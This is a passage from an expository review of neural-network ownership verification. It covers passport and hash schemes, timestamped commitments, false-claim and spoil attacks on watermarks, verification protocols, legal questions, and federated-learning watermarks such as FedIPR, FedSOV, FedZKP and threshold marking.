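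Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, describe a repair that uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of bits called a hash. Finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. An earlier scheme, Trapdoor Normalization, already made the signature a hash of the passport. A forger may still find a different passport that keeps the model accurate, but its hash will not match the signature in the weights. However, the owner can no longer choose what the signature spells.

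CHIP replaces the ordinary hash with a "chameleon" hash, for which the holder of a secret key can find matching inputs. The owner can then give each customer a different passport and certificate that lead to the same signature. An ownership claim has to pass four tests:

- the passport makes the suspect model accurate
- the signature in the weights matches the claimed one, with at most 5 percent of the bits wrong
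- the hash of the passport and certificate gives that signature
- the certificate decodes to a readable copyright notice

A customer can pass the first three but not the last, because only the owner's certificate contains readable text. In a CIFAR-10 test with five customers, each model worked normally with its own passport and fell below 21 percent accuracy with anyone else's. This also let the owner identify which customer had leaked a copy.

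CHIP also reduces the model's accuracy less. Xu and colleagues retested the journal version of Fan's scheme on four image datasets and found that it lowered AlexNet's average accuracy from 67.79 to 60.23 percent for the model that runs without a passport. With CHIP, the average was 67.64 percent. They attribute the older scheme's loss to forcing the filters to produce the signature directly. However, the hash only ties a passport to a signature. If a thief retrains the stolen copy to contain a new passport with its own matching hash, someone may still have to establish which passport came first.

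Researchers have since applied passports to language models. *SEAL* (2025) places one inside low-rank adaptation, which uses little compute to adjust a large model by training two small matrices. In tests on models including LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, a counterfeit had to be more than 60 percent similar to the hidden passport to avoid a clear loss of performance. *SEAL* describes reaching that similarity as practically impossible, but Chen and colleagues' forgeries succeeded without closely resembling the original, which is a reason for caution. *TrustErase* (2026) adapts the idea to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

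### Dates and evidence prepared in advance

A simpler defence against forgery is a timestamped commitment, a dated cryptographic record that fixes the evidence without revealing it. Liu and colleagues point out that a forger needs the finished model to work from, so if the owner makes the commitment before releasing the model, any forgery must have a later date. The owner can also include a name in the record, so the watermark doesn't have to contain one. This works for plain trigger sets and doesn't require the model's performance to depend on a secret key. It also resolves the dispute that Chen and colleagues' forged passports would cause. The commitment can't stop a thief from using the model, so a passport that customers need for every query still has a separate purpose.

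The reply depends on owners registering in time and on somebody trustworthy issuing the dates. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a record, and the argument doesn't help an owner who has already released a model without one.

More seriously, timestamps do not stop false claims, in which an accuser prepares evidence that wrongly marks an independently trained model as stolen. The accuser registers the evidence before the accused model exists, so the timestamps support the claim. Separately trained networks share many mistakes on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An accuser can therefore register pictures that are likely to mislead future models too, and present the shared mistakes as proof of copying.

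Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes (11 watermarks and five fingerprints) and tested the attack on six. The results depended partly on the threshold, the share of matches required as proof. With a threshold midway between the typical match rates for independent models and real copies, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on every data set. With a stricter threshold, equal to the lowest match rate among the copies, one scheme resisted the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But its threshold there was 100 percent, so a stolen copy that had lost a single planted label would not have been identified.

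They also tried the attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features in photographs, without knowing its design or training data. Amazon's model gave the prepared wrong answers for about 68 percent of the pictures, which exceeded even the strict thresholds of the five schemes that count matches, the highest of which was 59 percent. The accuser does not need an especially good model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0 percent accuracy was enough to accuse one with 86.3 percent at the middle threshold. But the accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

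The survey excludes marks in the weights, which Liu and colleagues dismiss as too easy to remove. Such marks may resist false claims better, though Liu and colleagues did not test this, since an accuser would have to choose a secret matrix before the weights are trained and still get the right message from them.

They suggest several defences, each with a drawback. The judge in a dispute could train some independent models and reject any evidence that flags them as stolen. An accuser might then probe those models and tailor the evidence so that it doesn't flag them, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. The judge could instead choose the trigger set, but every owner would then have to deal with the judge before releasing a model, even though few models are ever disputed. For fingerprints, the judge can make this choice after a dispute arises. Developers could also train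 their own models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 this cut the match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The reduced match rate is still above the middle threshold of 29 percent that Liu and colleagues had used for one of the trigger-set schemes.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, trace the problem in fingerprints to the accuser's freedom to use any answers two models happen to share. They showed that an accuser can exploit some newer fingerprints by choosing unusually easy pictures, which any competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence. In their alternative, the owner first registers a target, such as a 256-bit black-and-white logo. A computer then alters a set of pictures until the protected model's responses reproduce the logo. A suspect model counts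 as a copy only if its responses get fewer than about 32 percent of the logo's bits wrong. Random responses would pass less than once in a billion tries.

Both versions of FIT-Print identified all 48 altered or extracted copies and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models. IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6 percent of the same comparisons. However, the 144 comparisons reused a small group of models, all derived from four originals with two network designs. The one-in-a-billion figure also covers only chance matches, not matches that an accuser deliberately creates. Shao and colleagues simulated an accuser who prepared pictures with the help of unrelated models, and the error rates on independent models hardly changed. This is encouraging, but they designed this test of their own method, and Fan and colleagues had also defeated the forgeries they thought to try.

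## Proving ownership to others and sharing it among several parties

The firm with the animal model may have a mark that survives copying and a dated record that protects against later forgeries, but it still has to convince others that it owns the model. Li and Wang devote chapter 2 to this problem. The steps and figures here come from an open workshop paper that the chapter cites, *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021).

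### One notary or many agents

In the simplest protocol, the owner proves ownership to a third party, the notary. Before releasing the model, the owner asks the notary for a secret key that includes the date, and trains a mark based on that key into the model. In a dispute, the owner gives the notary the key, the program that checks for the mark, and access to the suspect model. The notary runs the program and publishes the result. If the owner would rather not show the notary its secrets, the two can use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result together without revealing their inputs.

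Li, Wang and Liew list several defects of this arrangement. The proof counts only among people who recognise the notary. An intruder who takes over the notary puts every proof in that community at risk, and anyone who floods its computers with requests can stop it from working at all. They therefore propose replacing the notary with a community of agents spread across a network:

1. Before release, the owner signs and broadcasts a message with the date and the hashes of the key, the checking program and a description of the model's design.
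2. The agents agree on a shared record of the message, which fixes its date.
3. In a dispute, the owner broadcasts the suspect model, the key and the program.
4. Agents who volunteer look up the date, run the program and report what they find.
5. The community decides by vote.

Agents earn credits for correct checks and can spend them on checks of their own models. An attacker who controls one agent gains little. However, a white-box check requires every agent to download the whole model. Multi-party computation among so many agents would take too many resources, so the owner's evidence is sent in a form that an eavesdropper can read.

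Researchers still tend to assume a single trusted authority. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for a watermark in text-to-image models, and its authority also obtains the suspect model's weights. Qi, Li and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on a suspect service's answers. They tested the secret prompts of two earlier trigger-set marks with a score for how badly a word fits its sentence, and both marks scored above 95 percent for suspicion. A thief who screened requests this way could recognise the test prompts and refuse to answer them.

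### Evidence that works only once

Anyone who learns the evidence can use it to destroy the mark in a stolen copy. If the evidence is a trigger set, the thief trains the copy to give random labels to those pictures. If the mark is in the weights, the thief runs the owner's training penalty in reverse. Li, Wang and Liew call this a spoil attack. The hashes in the community's record hide the evidence only until the first dispute, so an owner who wins one case may have no usable evidence for the next.

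In tests on five schemes in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percent for four of them and by 4.5 percent for the fifth, which Li and Wang had designed. Nobody knew whether a scheme could be provably secure against spoiling.

As a substitute, they suggest putting many marks in the model and revealing one per dispute. This works only if spoiling one mark leaves the others intact. To test this, they put 50 marks in a network and spoiled one at random. With a version of Uchida's weight mark, 95.3 percent of the marks still worked, but with ordinary trigger sets only 41.0 percent did. The weight method also allowed at least 1,000 separate marks, compared with 312 for trigger sets. Weight marks are therefore better suited to repeated disputes, but they require every agent to download the model.

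### Selling a marked model

When a model is sold, the buyer instead wants to be sure that none of the seller's marks remain, because the seller could use one later to reclaim the model. A dishonest seller will not hand over the key to a hidden mark, so the buyer needs a test that recognises a marked model without the key.

But Li, Wang and Liew also require a good mark to be covert, meaning nobody without the key can tell a marked model from a clean one much better than by guessing. This conflicts with giving the buyer a reliable test, because a thief can run the same test and keep altering a stolen copy until it passes as clean. Li, Wang and Liew conclude that a scheme suited to proving ownership may not suit a sale.

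A signed and dated record of the sale might be simpler. With it, the buyer could rebut a later claim even if the weights still contained a mark, provided that whoever judged the claim accepted such records.

### What the proof could establish in law

A successful check is evidence that one model came from another. A dated record also shows that somebody held that evidence by a certain day, but that person could be an employee who registered the employer's model first. The book does not cover whether the law gives the owner any right in the weights.

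Li, Wang and Liew treat a network as its owner's intellectual property because it costs so much to make. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a copied telephone directory, that effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright. The claimant has to prove a valid copyright and the copying of original elements. A watermark could help prove the copying, but it can't show whether numbers that a computer adjusted automatically are an original human work.

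Trade secret law may suit model owners better, because it does not require an author. It generally protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that keeps its model file on its own server has a better case than one that publishes it. A watermark could show that a rival's file came from the firm's, but the firm would still have to show that the rival got it improperly. US federal law does not treat reverse engineering as improper in itself, which could make it harder to act against a customer who trained an imitation on the service's answers. The firm could also rely on its contract with a customer who resold a licensed file.

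### Many owners of one model

Ownership is harder to prove in federated learning, where several clients train a model together and a server averages their weights. Chapter 10 presents FedIPR, which lets each client put its own secret marks in the shared model. The formula and results come from the open version, *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021).

During local training, each client adds two penalties to its ordinary loss. The first trains the model on a trigger set of slightly altered pictures. The second hides a message in the network's channel scales, and the client later reads the message with a secret matrix. The clients do not see each other's messages, so they may pull the same scales in opposite directions. If two clients used the same matrix, one with the message 010 and the other with 101, no set of scales could encode both messages.

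Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which the messages fit. Let K be the number of clients, N the bits in each message and M the number of channels available. If

KN ≤ M

and the clients' matrices do not duplicate one another in the mathematical sense (their columns are linearly independent), there are weights from which every client can read every bit. If KN is larger than M, there are weights for which the share of correct bits is at least

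(KN + M) / (2KN)

This is what one gets by counting M bits as correct and half of the remainder as correct by chance.

AlexNet has 896 usable channels in its last three layers. Ten clients with 50 bits each need 500, so all the bits fit. With 200 bits each they need 2,000, and the guaranteed share falls to 2,896/4,000, or 72.4 percent. Li, Fan and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data differed somewhat. The guarantees in this table follow from the theorem, and they measured the other figures.

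| Bits per client | Total bits | Guaranteed share correct | Measured share correct | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 100% | 99.80% | 89.76% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 94.8% | 99.61% | 89.50% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 79.9% | 94.24% | 89.46% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 72.4% | 87.14% | 88.53% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 64.9% | 75.36% | 88.43% |

The first row falls slightly short of the guarantee because the theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, and training also has to keep the model accurate. A client with a long message can tolerate the many errors in the last row. In another test, five clients with 400 bits each could read 75 percent of their bits, and an unmarked model would match that well by chance about once in 10^24 tries.

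Results for the trigger sets varied less, with the shared model giving between 97.6 and 99.9 percent of the planted labels for 5, 10 or 20 clients. Defensive averaging weakened the trigger sets more than the bits in the scales. With this method, the server discards or trims unusual contributions in case a client is trying to sabotage the model. Under one such rule, the model gave 63.25 percent of the planted labels, while the clients could still read 97.5 percent of the bits, both far above chance.

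Li, Fan and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by no more than 2 percent, but in one of their tests, with 20 clients and 100 bits each, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly more, from 76.52 to 74.29 percent. The messages in the scales caused most of the loss, since trigger sets alone lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. Results were similar for DistilBERT, a small transformer that classifies sentences.

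FedIPR can also expose free-riders, clients who contribute nothing but still receive the finished model. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this with 20 honest clients and two free-riders. One free-rider sent back old copies of the model, and the other sent old copies disguised with random noise. The server checked each client's contribution for that client's own message. Within 30 rounds, it could read the honest clients' messages with almost 100 percent accuracy, while its accuracy for the free-riders stayed at about 50 percent, the rate for guessing.

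These opponents made little effort, however. The penalty for the message depends only on the scales and the client's matrix, so a free-rider could train the message into the model without any data. The check also requires clients to show the server the secrets they would later use to prove ownership.

### Larger groups and stronger credentials

FedIPR's main limit is the number of clients it can support. As more join, the share of correct bits guaranteed by its theorem falls towards one half, which is no better than guessing. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that each client needs more than 40 bits, so 10,000 clients would need over 400,000 channels. Their ResNet-18 had 2,048 available.

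Fan, Yang and Gu had all worked on FedIPR, and in 2023 they were among the co-authors of two papers that criticised it. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that FedIPR's detection rate falls towards 50 percent in large groups, and pointed out that FedIPR, like Uchida's scheme, is open to ambiguity attacks.

FedSOV accommodates many clients by giving the whole group one watermark. Each client creates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps to itself. The server joins the public keys and hashes them into a fixed-length string, which every client trains into the model. To claim ownership, a client shows that the string is in the suspect model and then signs a random message from the verifier with its private key. A forger would have to break the signature scheme. In the reported tests, clients could read more than 99 percent of the watermark however many took part.

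The verifier has to tolerate some errors because a thief may have damaged the mark. A forger could exploit this tolerance by looking for a public key whose hash is nearly right. Yang and colleagues calculate that the chance of a successful forgery stays below 1 in 2^128 for a 2,048-bit mark as long as at least 82.1 percent of it is readable. However, the matrix for reading the mark is public, so a thief knows exactly what to damage.

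*FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) deals with verifiers who might leak or misuse the evidence. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it. Each client picks a secret string of bits s and publishes a random matrix A together with

y = A·s ⊕ e

where e is a string with a fixed number of deliberate errors and ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Cryptographers believe that recovering s from A and y is extremely hard. The server hashes everyone's A and y into the shared mark.

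In each round of the proof, the client seals three values and the verifier chooses at random which two to open. A cheat can prepare for two of the three possible choices, so they pass a round with probability 2/3. The probability of passing 50 rounds is below two in a billion. Because the verifier never opens all three values in a round, the client's secret remains usable after a dispute, unlike the trigger sets in chapter 2's protocols. The method is less convincing against a thief who tries to spoil the mark than against impersonation, because the mark itself is public here too and the security proof assumes that a thief damages only a limited number of its bits.

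### Requiring a majority

All of these schemes let one client claim the model alone. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) explains why a group might not want this. If five hospitals train a model together, they may want any three of them to be able to prove where it came from, but no single hospital to be able to claim it or remove the mark.

The method starts from a secret key with one random number for each weight in the model. For each number, a trusted dealer draws a random parabola whose height at zero equals the number, and tells each hospital the height at a different point. Three hospitals could recover the number because three points determine a parabola, but two would learn nothing about it, since parabolas of any height at zero can pass through their two points. The hospitals can also set this up without a dealer, but that requires more communication.

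Each hospital multiplies its share by a public constant to get a piece of the key, and all five pieces add up to the whole. In every training round, each hospital scales its piece and adds it to its weights. The server sees only the total, which moves the shared model slightly in the direction of the key. To check a suspect model, three hospitals each compare the model's weights with their own share, then combine the results to get the model's similarity to the full key without having to assemble the key. They accept the model as theirs if the similarity is at least four standard deviations above the average for unmarked models, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000.

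Bakr and colleagues tested the mark in image classifiers with up to 128 clients, and it stayed above the threshold throughout. When each client added an independent key instead, the marks diluted one another and could not be detected with 16 or more clients. The shared mark lowered accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point on each of three data sets. On CIFAR-100 it survived the removal of 90 percent of the weights, and further training on up to a fifth of the data did not erase it without substantially lowering accuracy. Distillation removed it when the thief had enough data.

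The rule also means that three hospitals can prevent the other two from proving ownership by refusing to cooperate. The tests assume that clients follow the protocol during training and have similar data. The group also needs the suspect model's file.

A shared mark also doesn't show which client leaked the model. Li, Wang and Liew suggested that the server put a different surveillance mark in each client's copy, but then every client has to trust the server. Xu, Hu and colleagues observe in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks For Federated Learning* that earlier marks either could not identify the source of a leak or required access to the weights. They aim to trace leaks using only a model's answers.

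### Tracing the training data

Chapter 11 covers a similar problem for the owners of training data. A wildlife photographer may suspect that a firm trained its animal model on her pictures without permission. According to its abstract, the chapter formally defines meaningful auditing and requires any audit to withstand attempts by a developer to remove the traces of the data and attempts by anyone to forge a rival claim to it.

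The result is largely negative. Existing methods could trace data after several kinds of change to the model, but not when the data had been used in ways the owner did not control. For example, the photographer might test for species labels when the developer had used her pictures to train a model that sharpens images. These methods therefore cannot settle who owns the data, according to the chapter.

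Qi and colleagues later described the same difficulty. They note that data owners can mark their data but cannot control how someone else trains on it, and they therefore consider such marks insufficient to prove ownership of a model against a well-informed thief.

Data owners do better when they take part in the training. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) covers clients who jointly adapt a language model. Some of them train on text they have marked with a private key, and later query a suspect model to check for the watermark. The paper's method, CamoMark, was the only one in its comparison whose watermark remained fully detectable under every averaging rule tested. But these clients compute their own updates and can shape them to get past the server's filters. The photographer cannot do this if she discovers the firm's model only after it is finished.
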